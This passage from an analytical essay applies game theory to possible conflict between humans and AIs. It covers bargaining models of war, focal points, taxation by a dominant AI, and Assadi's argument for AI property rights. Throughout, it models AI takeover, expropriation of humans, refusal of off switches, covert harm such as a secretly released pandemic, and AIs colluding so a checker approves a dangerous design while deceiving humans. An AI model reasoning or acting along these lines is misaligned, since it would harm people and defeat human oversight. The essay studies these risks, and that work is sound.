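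The lawyer also takes it for granted that the accountant's office belongs to the accountant, but an AI strong enough to take people's property would compare trading with taking it. Comparative advantage shows only that trading with people can be better for the AI than ignoring them. Suppose the AI would use 5 units of computing power a day to maintain its servers itself, while people would do it for goods that take the AI 3 units to make, so hiring them saves 2 units a day. If their land and electricity could supply the AI with another 4 units a day, it would do better by taking them than by trading, unless its losses in the fight were too great.

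So the losses from a fight matter as much as the gains from trade. Humans who were losing could destroy what the AI wanted to capture, and Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would do this automatically after an AI takeover. The same kind of leverage made the two strong players in the earlier example leave C's goods alone. An AI that could win quickly and with little damage would not have this reason to hold back, and Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not protect humans from it.

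### A deal that both sides prefer to war

Even enemies with nothing to trade have a reason to avoid war, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explores this using the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of them and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability *p*, A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With an even chance of victory and 20% of the resources destroyed, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

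A will accept any share that is at least as large as what it expects from war. B will accept a deal if what is left over is at least as large as what B expects. So both do at least as well under a deal as in a war if A's share lies between

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

In the example, that means between 0.4 and 0.6. The range is always *d* wide, because a peaceful deal lets the two sides divide what war would destroy.

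A deal therefore exists even when one side is much stronger, but the weaker side may get very little. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 0.76 from war, so humans could get at most 0.24 and might have to accept as little as 0.04. If it were certain to win, humans could get at most 0.2, the share that war would destroy. If it could also win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave them anything.

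The model also does not predict which acceptable deal the two sides will choose. An equal split or the existing division might serve as a focal point. But under current law an AI owns nothing, so an AI with a real chance of winning would prefer war to the existing division.

### When the two sides misjudge their strength

One reason wars happen instead of deals is that the two sides can disagree about who would win. Suppose each gives itself a 60% chance of victory. Each then wants at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and a deal can just satisfy both. If each gives itself 65%, each wants at least 0.52 and no deal can satisfy both. No deal is possible when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of A's chances by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 0.25 here.

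Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely about their chances of winning a war. Test scores don't translate into those chances, and the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from. They might fight mainly through computer networks, with weapons nobody had used before. Each might also exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

Two sides that are unsure who would win can still make a deal if they agree on the odds. The greater danger is that their estimates differ, perhaps because they analyse evidence differently. Goldstein worries in particular that people will regard AIs as tools that could never win. Humans who were certain of victory would insist on a share of 0.8, and the AI would accept the remaining 0.2 only if it put its own chances at 25% or less.

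### When power is shifting

Two sides that agree about their present strength may still fight if they expect it to change. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two rounds. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 10% chance in the second. A war destroys 20% of the resources in both rounds, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left in both.

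Humans who attack at once expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the AI could let them have everything in the first round, which is worth 1. But in the second round the AI would expect 0.72 from war, so humans could get at most 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.28, and humans do better by attacking.

Both sides would be better off if the AI could promise humans half of the second round's resources as well. Humans would then get 1.5, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it expects from an immediate war. But once the AI was stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise. The AI might also see a human attack coming and strike first.

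A smaller shift would be less dangerous. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 70%, they could count on at least 0.56 in the second round, so a peaceful deal would be easy to find. Goldstein is most concerned about sudden jumps in AI capability, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Conceding some of the disputed issues would also shift power. An AI that agreed to let humans install an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so no small concession may be available.

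### Limits that both sides can recognise

Two sides at war may still want to limit the fighting, and Schelling argued that they need conspicuous stopping places to do so. A shoreline is one, because it is hard to find another obvious line just beyond it. The rule against using nuclear weapons is another, because each side expects the other to refrain.

Goldstein argues that many of these focal points would be missing in a war between humans and AIs. AIs may have no cities or territory, and no distinction between soldiers and civilians. Their data centres may be in the middle of human cities, so attacking them would kill people. Biological weapons, which human armies treat as a separate category, might not affect AIs at all. If humans wanted AIs to spare human civilians, they would have no equivalent group to spare in return.

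This argument combines two problems. One is whether AIs would recognise the same limits as people. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cities, civilians and the laws of war, so an AI that resembled them could probably guess that people had "spare the cities" in mind as the limit. Models often chose different options from people in matching games, which is less encouraging, but the questions in those games were much more obscure.

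The other problem is that an AI might have no reason to respect a limit it recognised. It may have no civilians for humans to threaten, but it may have other things to lose, such as power stations, chip factories and data centres, and humans could offer to spare those. If it had copies of itself in many places, though, losing one data centre might matter little to it.

### When focal points can help

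Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. The table shows one side's payoffs.

| | Other fights a limited war | Other fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a limited war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Fight a total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the other side shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 0.4*p* and total war is worth 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.2*p*. Restraint is better when

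0.4*p* > 0.1 + 0.2*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/2.

If each side puts the probability of the other's restraint at exactly one half, both choices are worth 0.2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A focal point could then determine which equilibrium they reach, since even a slight reason to expect restraint from the other side would make restraint the better choice.

Now suppose that fighting a total war against a restrained opponent had a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and as we saw, no focal point can produce cooperation in a single round of that game. Cooperation would fail even if only one side had the higher payoff. For example, if only the AI had it, the AI would choose total war, and humans who expected this would do the same.

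Focal points can help only if neither side would gain by breaking a limit that the other respects. The obstacle is then distrust, which a shared focal point can overcome. If either side would gain, the payoffs have to change first. Trade changes them in Salib and Goldstein's model if it is valuable enough, and so does the ability to hit back. A side that breaks a small limit today may lose more than it gained when its opponent breaks the same limit tomorrow, so restraint can last through a long war for the same reasons as cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the threat of retaliation does not deter a sudden attack that would leave the other side unable to respond.

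In an intermediate case, where the payoff from a one-sided total war is 0.39, the game is still a stag hunt, but each side must be about 91% sure of the other's restraint to hold back itself. A weak or ambiguous focal point might not give them that much confidence.

### Would Goldstein's remedies work?

To prevent misjudgements, Goldstein recommends better tests of what AIs can do, research into how they reach decisions, and AIs that analyse evidence much as people do. These measures should help the two sides agree about who would win a war. But they can't solve the problem of shifting power, and better forecasts might make it worse. In the two-round example, humans attack because they foresee how weak they will become.

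He would deal with shifting power by slowing the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. This seems the most useful of his proposals, if humans start early. Once an AI had a good chance of winning a war, it might refuse such limits for the same reason it would refuse an off switch.

Salib and Goldstein would likewise deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves. They would also deny them a broad right to privacy, because privacy would make the AIs' strength harder to judge. AIs could keep their property and contracts only if they didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous. Some condition like this is necessary, because trade would make AIs richer as well as giving them a reason to keep the peace. Humans could enforce it only while they were strong enough to take the rights away.

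Goldstein suggests creating the missing focal points by making AIs more like their human opponents. They might have bodies, separate civilian and military systems, or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which is to publish a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. The price list seems promising because it would give the AI something to lose and let both sides know what to expect. A territory would do this too, but it would also give the AI a base from which to grow stronger.

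Two of Goldstein's remedies conflict. He wants AIs to resemble humans so that humans and AIs can coordinate, but he also wants AIs to differ from one another so that they find it hard to act together against humans. Making all AIs more like humans would probably also make them more like each other.

### An AI that fears its own creation

All these arrangements require each side to expect something of the other. Two economists describe AIs that would refrain from unlimited conquest without any shared convention, because such conquest would be bad for their own goals.

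Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a paperclip maximizer in a world where the strong can take everything from the weak. The maximizer starts with no power, and to gain any it would have to build and switch on another AI that specialised in acquiring power. That second AI would be stronger and would want power instead of paperclips, so it would keep all the resources for itself. The maximizer foresees this and never switches it on. It remains too weak to rob anyone and gets its wire by trading, so humans lose nothing.

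Gans extends the usual worry that humans can't control a more powerful AI, suggesting that perhaps an AI can't either. But his argument rests on strong assumptions. He concedes that his result would fail if an AI could improve itself and keep its original goals, because it would then have nothing to fear from becoming more powerful. It is also unclear whether an AI needs a specialised successor to take things by force, since the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 already had the skills to break into another organisation's systems.

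The paperclip maximizer in the model is also certain that it would lose control of any powerful helper it built. Suppose instead that the helper might stay loyal, and that the maximizer can make 100 clips by trading, 10,000 with a loyal helper, and none if the helper turns on it. It should build the helper if the chance of loyalty is above 1%. When the possible gain is large enough, an AI that cares only about the average number of clips will take a risk that looks reckless to humans, even if it understands the control problem perfectly.

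### A predator that takes only part

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) assumes that the AI can overpower humans and control any AI it creates. In one version of his model, humans have nowhere to flee, and the AI can either take everything they produce or tax them and leave them enough to keep working.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first round by taking everything, *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later round once people have little reason to work, and *T* what it gets in every round by taxing them. Taxing is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), so the AI prefers to tax when

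δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, suppose people make 10 units a round if they can keep 4, but only 2 units a round after losing everything. The AI can tax them 6 units every round, or take all 10 now and 2 in each later round. Taxing is better when δ is above 1/2. At 0.9, taxing is worth 60 units, compared with 28 for taking everything.

Thompson argues that an AI would probably be patient enough, since it doesn't age and can make backups of itself. In his model humans survive, but on whatever terms make them most productive for the AI. The AI never trades with them, because taxing them always brings it more, and Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy enough to work.

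Even the people's survival depends on their output being worth more to the AI than any other use of their land, energy and materials. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, an argument that has the difficulty described above. Suppose the AI could give up 50 units once to replace the people with machines, and then collect 7 units a round instead of 6. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra unit in each later round is worth 9 in total, so the AI keeps taxing people. At 0.99 it is worth 99, so the AI replaces them. Patience protects people from an AI that needs them, but it makes an AI more willing to replace them if it could do slightly better without them.

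An AI might also be less patient than its possible lifespan suggests. If it expects its owner to replace it next year with a newer model, or a rival AI to overpower it, it has little future income to protect and more reason to take everything now.

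## The argument that AIs would respect human property

In the models of war, trade and taxation above, humans are safe only while they can work, pay or do damage. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks people might be safe even without any of these. In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post he last edited in January 2026, he argues that AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone, for fear of what might happen to theirs. His argument has five steps:

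1. There will be many AIs, and none will be able to take over alone.
2. Each will own property and want to keep it.
3. They will rely on a shared expectation that property is secure, which serves as a focal point.
4. If AIs took what humans own, this expectation would weaken, and each AI would have to fear being next.
5. Taking human property would therefore cost each AI more than it gained.

The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe depends on trade, so it lasts only while AIs want something from people, whereas Assadi's argument doesn't require human labour to be useful. In his account, people could live entirely off land and shares. They wouldn't have to fight for their property, as owners do in the hawk-dove game, because the AIs' concern for their own property would protect them.

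In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Assadi told Daniel Filan that property is useful because it saves people from having to look for an empty house every night and gives a restaurant owner a reason to keep the floor clean. He doesn't think respect for property is a human instinct, which helps his case, since AIs may lack human instincts. Among hunter-gatherers, a skilled hunter has to share his kills, and the group may ridicule, ostracise or eventually murder him if he refuses. But these groups coordinated on that rule for most of human history, so secure property must be necessary for complex economies, as Assadi believes, but not for all cooperation.

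The second step also has a problem, because a company has little reason to train an expensive AI that can keep its wages. Assadi answered that companies would train AIs that choose to hand over most of their wages, which would give companies a commercial reason to make AIs share human goals. Filan objected that a company able to do this could train its AIs to do whatever it wanted, so property rights would hardly matter. Assadi agreed that property rights would add much less if companies could rely on such training forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift over the generations, and he wants the property system in place when that happens. As a compromise, the law could give the company a share of each AI's earnings.

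### Hanson, Grace and Barnett

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell and needn't care much what the locals value, as long as the locals respect their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. He didn't explain why robots would keep doing so once they were strong enough to choose a different law.

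Katja Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, but she explains how it could hold in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to loot a weak minority must win over most of the group's power without the rest finding out, and the people they approach risk punishment just for keeping quiet. Even if the plot succeeded, the looters would be left in a smaller group with a precedent for looting minorities. The next plot would be easier to organise, and many of them could expect a significant chance of being its target. This is Assadi's fourth step, and Grace argues that it doesn't depend on anything specific to humans.

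She still regarded law as second best. In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, she wrote that AIs that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than AIs that had different values but traded with people.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that legal freedoms would let AIs of roughly human ability pursue their goals openly instead of hiding them from owners who could shut them down. A paperclip maximizer that could own property would have the same reason for buying clips as the maximizer in the earlier example had for buying wire.

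A commenter on Barnett's post objected that whatever the law forbids, an AI that would gain by doing it will look for ways to do it secretly. For example, an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it loses everything when caught, it expects to end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so it goes ahead. Barnett replied that people with conflicting goals usually live in peace because their institutions make it worthwhile, and that a well-designed law could do the same for the vast majority of AIs. This may be true of open theft, but a theft that nobody detects sets no precedent, so an AI's fear of becoming the next victim can't deter it.

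### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth he estimates at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they refrain from seizing this wealth mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

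The loot would come to about $3,000 for each person in the other states. Someone with $150,000 should refuse it if robbing Alaska would raise their chance of later losing everything by more than 2 percentage points. So the fear of being robbed next could be enough to protect Alaska.

However, Alaskans also have jobs, friends in other states and plenty of guns, and we can't tell from the example which of these protects them. Filan also pointed out that an American from another state is in much the same position as an Alaskan. Any excuse for robbing Alaskans would apply almost as well to Montanans. AIs would not resemble humans so obviously.

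Grace suggested looking instead at people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and some foreigners. These people do lose property, sometimes by force and sometimes under the guise of justice. Her impression was that they are usually much better off than they would be without law, but she hadn't looked into it extensively.

Assadi also imagines AIs reasoning in the words of a famous poem: "first they came for the humans, and I did not speak out". Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor behind the original, supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime only when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His story shows that persecution can spread, but he didn't anticipate this until it had reached his own church. The argument works only if AIs foresee this spread before they take anything.

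### What collapsed under War Communism

Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence that insecure property is ruinous. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' produce and banned private trade, a policy known as War Communism. Assadi said in the interview with Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population.

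Economic historians agree that the collapse was enormous. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimated Russia's national income for each year from 1913 to 1928. They kept the borders fixed, which matters because about a fifth of the empire's people ended up outside the Soviet state. By 1921, national income was more than three-fifths below its 1913 level, and the food available per person had fallen by more than half. In the spring of 1919, an average worker in Petrograd (now St Petersburg) ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day.

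Markevich and Harrison give an even worse figure for wages than Assadi does. By the end of the civil war, money wages apparently bought only 4% of what they had bought before the First World War. But workers were by then living on stored goods and barter, so money wages are a poor measure of how much they consumed.

Confiscation doesn't explain the whole collapse. In 1917 national income was already nearly a fifth below its 1913 level, and the Bolsheviks took power only late that year. Food shortages in the cities had set off the revolution that February, and the system for distributing food was already breaking down. More than half of the remaining income disappeared over the next four years, but these were also years of civil war, epidemics and famine. Markevich and Harrison estimate that war and civil conflict caused 13 million excess deaths between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight of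 them on the battlefields of the First World War. In 1920 the Red Army used more than 10% of that year's national income.

The effects of war and policy are hard to separate, even by looking at the recovery, because the Bolsheviks allowed a mixed economy from 1921, just as the fighting was ending. By 1928, national income was almost 10% above its 1913 level, though income per person was still about 3% below it. The records are poorest for the civil war years. Confiscation surely made things much worse, but these figures don't show how much. Some of the harm came directly from brigades that caused hunger by stripping the farming regions of grain, rather than from lost confidence.

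A bigger problem for Assadi's argument is that the Bolsheviks robbed the producers themselves. They took grain from the peasants who grew it and factories from the people who ran them, so it isn't surprising that production fell. The humans in Assadi's scenario produce nothing, so AIs could take their land and shares and go on working as before, unless the seizure frightened the AIs. War Communism therefore supports the third step of the argument, since producers need to trust that they will keep what they make, but it provides little evidence about the fourth step, on which human safety depends.

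### When robbing humans would pay

Let *G* be an AI's share of the loot, *L* what it would lose if the practice spread to it, and *p* the amount by which robbing humans raises the probability of that loss. An AI that cares about its average result gains from expropriation when

*G* > *pL*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI would gain 1 and could lose 50. Its expected loss equals its gain when *p* is 2%, so any greater risk deters it. For example, it expects to lose 2.5 if *p* is 5%, but only 0.5 if *p* is 1%, in which case it joins in.

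The size of *G* depends on how much people own. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property by earning more and investing it. Barnett argues in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that people could still be well off as their relative influence shrank, like aristocrats who adapted to a changing world. Suppose AIs own everything that humans don't, divide what they seize from humans in proportion to their wealth, and would lose everything if such seizures spread. If humans own a share *h* of all wealth, the smallest probability of spread that deters the AIs is *h*/(1 − *h*).

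| Humans' share of all wealth | Extra risk needed to deter AIs |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 100% |
| **25%** | 33% |
| **10%** | 11% |
| **2%** | 2% |

On these assumptions, people become safer as their share of property shrinks. AIs would have the strongest incentive to seize human property early on, while people still owned much of the world, but people might then be strong enough to defend it. Any damage from fighting would also reduce *G*.

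AIs that own nothing have an *L* of zero, which is why Assadi wants to give them property. A more distant loss also counts for less. If the danger is ten years away and an AI values each year 5% less than the one before, a loss of 50 counts as about 30 today, and the risk must be 3.3% to deter the AI. If it values each year 20% less, the risk must be about 19%.

In the interview, Assadi argued that expropriating humans could hurt even the strongest AIs, including those certain that nobody would ever rob them. Weaker AIs might fear for their own savings and go on strike or demand higher wages. If the strongest AIs pay them 20 a year and fear raises those wages by 5%, the extra 1 a year cancels a gain of 1 from robbing humans after one year. Filan replied that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy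 their computers first. He added that small, cheap models may always be best for simple jobs, in which case the strongest AIs would have to build new ones.

The inequality also assumes that the AIs decide together. Suppose a joint seizure would give each AI 1 and raise its risk of losing 50 by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 5. All the AIs are then better off if nobody steals. But an AI that is sure the others will go ahead faces the extra risk whatever it does. It joins in because it can expect −4 from joining and −5 from staying out. If the others respect property, an AI that attacks alone will fail and be punished. "Everyone respects property" and "everyone loots" are therefore both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and an AI will refrain only if it expects enough of the others to refrain.

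Filan worried that one AI expropriating someone could start a chain reaction, because the others would then have less reason to hold back. He imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing this. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would is about 39%. Assadi called this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

### A line between useful and useless owners

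Filan's main objection is that *p* might be close to zero. After robbing humans, AIs could say that only useless owners had lost their property, so an AI that still did useful work would have little to fear. Grace had described the same danger, writing that an obvious boundary may look like "a good stopping point on a slippery slope". If the boundary reduced the extra risk from 10% to 1%, the AIs in the example above would gain by robbing humans.

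Such boundaries can hold. Assadi's own proposal would end human ownership of AIs, and he compares this to the abolition of slavery. In the United States, abolition cancelled a huge amount of what the law had treated as property, mostly without compensating the owners. People still owned land and factories afterwards and kept investing in them. Robbing humans would differ from abolition, which ended a terrible wrong, but abolition suggests that people can stop recognising one kind of property without losing confidence in the rest.

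Assadi replied to Filan that the useful AIs of today expect to become useless themselves. He imagines three grades of AI, with A the weakest and C the best. The A's still do some of the work, but one day newer models will do all of it better. The A's will then be living off their savings, as the humans were. If they have helped to establish that useless owners may lose everything, they will be the next to lose their property. Assadi noted that this rule resembles the maxim that whoever doesn't work shall not eat.

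This reply is clever because the boundary could later be used against the AIs that drew it. Suppose an AI is 80% sure that it will become obsolete, and thinks that if it does, there is only a 5% chance that having robbed humans would lead later AIs to rob it when they otherwise wouldn't have. Robbing humans then adds 4 percentage points to its risk of being robbed, which is twice what it takes to deter an AI with 1 to gain and 50 to lose.

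But the newer AIs also need a reason to spare the A's. They might have one if they expected still newer AIs to treat them as they had treated the A's. Each generation would then spare the one before it to be spared in turn. This is an equilibrium if another generation is likely enough to come. But it is also an equilibrium for every generation to rob the one before it. In that case, an A that spared humans would give up its gain of 1 and lose its savings anyway.

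The chain also breaks if everyone knows which generation will be the last, just as cooperation unravels in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The last generation could safely rob all the others, so no earlier one would have a reason to spare anyone. Assadi's reply therefore works only if AIs can never be sure that progress has ended. Filan thought that AI designs might eventually reach a physical limit, though he found it plausible that progress would continue long after AIs had overtaken humans. Assadi answered that tastes and ways of doing business would keep changing even at that limit, so the AIs best suited to one fad might be useless for the next.

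People already face a version of this choice in how they treat animals. Filan observed that humans kill pigs without worrying that AIs might follow their example, and he thought that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians. Assadi replied that most people have never considered the matter, whereas AIs will know that newer AIs are coming. He also said that animals don't observe a rule against killing one another, so they aren't part of a shared system as human owners would be. He added that his own argument was perhaps a reason for him to go back to being vegetarian. People may reasonably doubt that future AIs will care how humans treated pigs, but today's AIs could also doubt that their successors will care how their predecessors treated humans.

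### AIs with nothing to fear

An AI that can keep upgrading itself can avoid becoming obsolete. Assadi asked why humans couldn't keep upgrading too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought this would be harder because nobody designed the human brain to be easy to upgrade, whereas engineers can design an AI that way, record how they trained it and inspect all its artificial neurons. If upgrades reduced an AI's chance of obsolescence from 80% to 10%, the extra risk in the earlier example would fall from 4% to 0.5%, and robbing humans would again be worth the risk.

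But the upgrade would have to leave the AI's goals intact. If a paperclip maximizer came out of an upgrade with a different goal, its savings would no longer go toward making paperclips, just as if another AI had taken them. The maximizer in Gans's model refused to build a stronger AI for a similar reason. Assadi's reply is therefore weakest for AIs that can make themselves more capable without changing their goals, and these may also be the most dangerous ones.

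An AI may also not mind who holds its wealth. A paperclip maximizer loses nothing if a newer AI takes over its factory and makes more paperclips there. If AIs expect their successors to share their goals, *L* is close to zero and the prospect of losing their own property next is no threat. The argument works only if AIs have different goals, or at least don't trust later models to share theirs. Successive versions from a single developer might have goals too similar for the argument to work.

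Other AIs might care about their own holdings, but not for long. Assadi would give property only to AIs with persistent desires, and he didn't think the models of early 2026 qualified. An AI that wants only to win today's game of chess could use more computing power now but has no use for savings later. An AI that expects to become obsolete can spend its money before that happens. If it has spent 40 of its 50, it has only 10 left to lose, so deterring it takes a 10% risk of loss instead of 2%.

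Assadi thinks property rights would still leave humans at some risk. He put the chance of something like extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if people followed his advice and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He was most worried about a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of AIs, that quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy, because it could rob everyone else without needing anyone's trust afterwards.

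## Whether AIs would settle on a convention that excludes humans

AIs could keep property secure among themselves without extending it to humans. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by moving to such a rule. He considers three rules they might adopt, which would protect the property of only a single superintelligent AI, only agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only AIs.

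### One AI that needs nobody

An AI that could defeat everyone and run an economy alone wouldn't need a convention. Nobody would be left to learn from its theft or to rob it later. Its only losses would come from the fight, and the arrangement would last because nobody could challenge it.

The usual argument that one AI could get that far ahead is that it improves its own software, which makes it better at improving its software further. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is 2, each doubling of total research takes half as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, so progress keeps slowing.

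Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. But past progress also relied on more chips and more data, which AIs couldn't obtain quickly enough to sustain an explosion. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5% to 10%.

He expects AIs to gain power gradually instead, because their skills are so uneven. When he wrote, the best models beat nearly all professional programmers at contest problems but couldn't fully replace a junior developer. AIs like these would need people for a while and would build their businesses under human law. This explains why AIs might start out inside the human property system, but they would stay only if they still had a lot to lose by leaving. A group of AIs that could act as one would be as dangerous as a single AI.

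### Agreements that humans can't check

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022, claims that AIs could form a group that excludes humans. Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, and says that in the obvious equilibrium they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He reasons that superintelligences could make agreements by examining one another's code, while humans can't reliably reason about that code.

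In his example, people use an AI with a hidden goal of making paperclips to check the designs of an AI with a hidden goal of making staples. The staple AI could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to take the deal and approve a dangerous design, while the humans still believe the two AIs are working against each other.

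People can benefit from rules they had no part in making, so Yudkowsky's reason why humans couldn't take part in the agreement doesn't show that it would leave them unprotected. A baby, for example, can own a house without being able to sign a contract. But humans would lose the chance to bargain, so the AIs would need some other reason to protect them, such as concern for humans or fear of being the next to lose protection.

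### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players defect because neither player's choice can depend on the other's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) removes this restriction by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing on its player's behalf.

We can use the payoffs from Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Now suppose both players submit this program:

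*If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs' texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing only its own program, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even though the players never meet again.

This program is also safe to try, because a player who submits it loses nothing if the other player doesn't. Against a program that always defects, it defects too and gets 1, the most any program could get. A hunter who goes after the stag alone, by contrast, gets nothing.

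However, the two texts have to be identical, so an extra space in one would make both programs defect. Two designers who want to cooperate therefore face much the same problem as two people trying to write down the same number.

They also have to agree on terms. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minmax payoff, as in the folk theorem but without repetition. A single text can give the players different roles. For example, A could propose a program in which B always cooperates and A defects a third of the time. A would then average about 3.3 and B would average 2. B would do better to accept than to reject and get 1, but B could propose the same deal with the roles reversed. If each submits its own proposal, the texts differ and both get 1.

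The designers face the same problem as the two companies with their plugs. A program that treats both players equally would be an obvious compromise, since it gives each of them 3, but the method gives the designers no rule for choosing it. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself, leaving both with a bad result. They describe equilibrium selection as an important and neglected research topic.

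Other programs can cooperate without having identical texts. One that Oesterheld designed cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. But each step has a 1% chance of ending the chain with cooperation, which every earlier step then copies. The chain takes about 100 steps on average, and both programs always end up cooperating. A program that always defects against this one gets an average payoff of only 1.03.

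Humans might take part through their own programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with AI managers whose code anyone can read. Each fund prefers to spend its last $10,000 cleaning up its own town, but both would be better off if both gave the money to fighting climate change. The AIs could make that deal for them. Humans could use AI representatives in the same way to deal with superintelligences, but only if they could trust the representatives. Yudkowsky's checker that values paperclips was supposed to be a representative humans could trust.

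### Cooperation between similar agents

AIs may also cooperate if they are merely similar. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a game in which each player sees only a number that measures how differently the two players make their decisions. In the simplest version, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no larger than the threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

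With the same payoffs as before, suppose both players set their thresholds at 1, so they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But the gap between their thresholds also makes the other player defect 10% of the time, which lowers the first player's average payoff by 0.3, so the first player ends up worse off.

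This game has many equilibria too. If both players set their thresholds at 0.5, they each cooperate half the time and receive an average payoff of 2, and neither gains by changing its threshold alone. Thresholds of 0, at which both always defect, are also an equilibrium. The paper partly solves the selection problem. For a class of symmetric games, and with a suitable measure of difference, it proves that only one equilibrium is the best available and that this equilibrium treats both players equally. But the players still have to reach it, and neural networks that started from random settings and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks did better if they had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated partners.

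Agents trained this way cooperate with partners like themselves and defect against others, which gives humans some reason to worry. The similarity measure compares how agents decide, whatever they are made of, so a human could in principle count as similar. But AIs with the same design or training data would qualify much more easily.

Some language models already respond to information about similarity. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and made the full switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected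 at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. (Each figure comes from only ten runs.)

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the similarity score even when it was random noise. When models instead judged similarity themselves by reading their partner's reasoning, they consistently rated it high and cooperated more reliably. So AIs might cooperate because they believe they are alike, whether or not they are.

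Kundu and colleagues found that this kind of cooperation became very difficult with more than two players, so it would be a weak basis for an agreement among Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences.

### What opaque networks prevent

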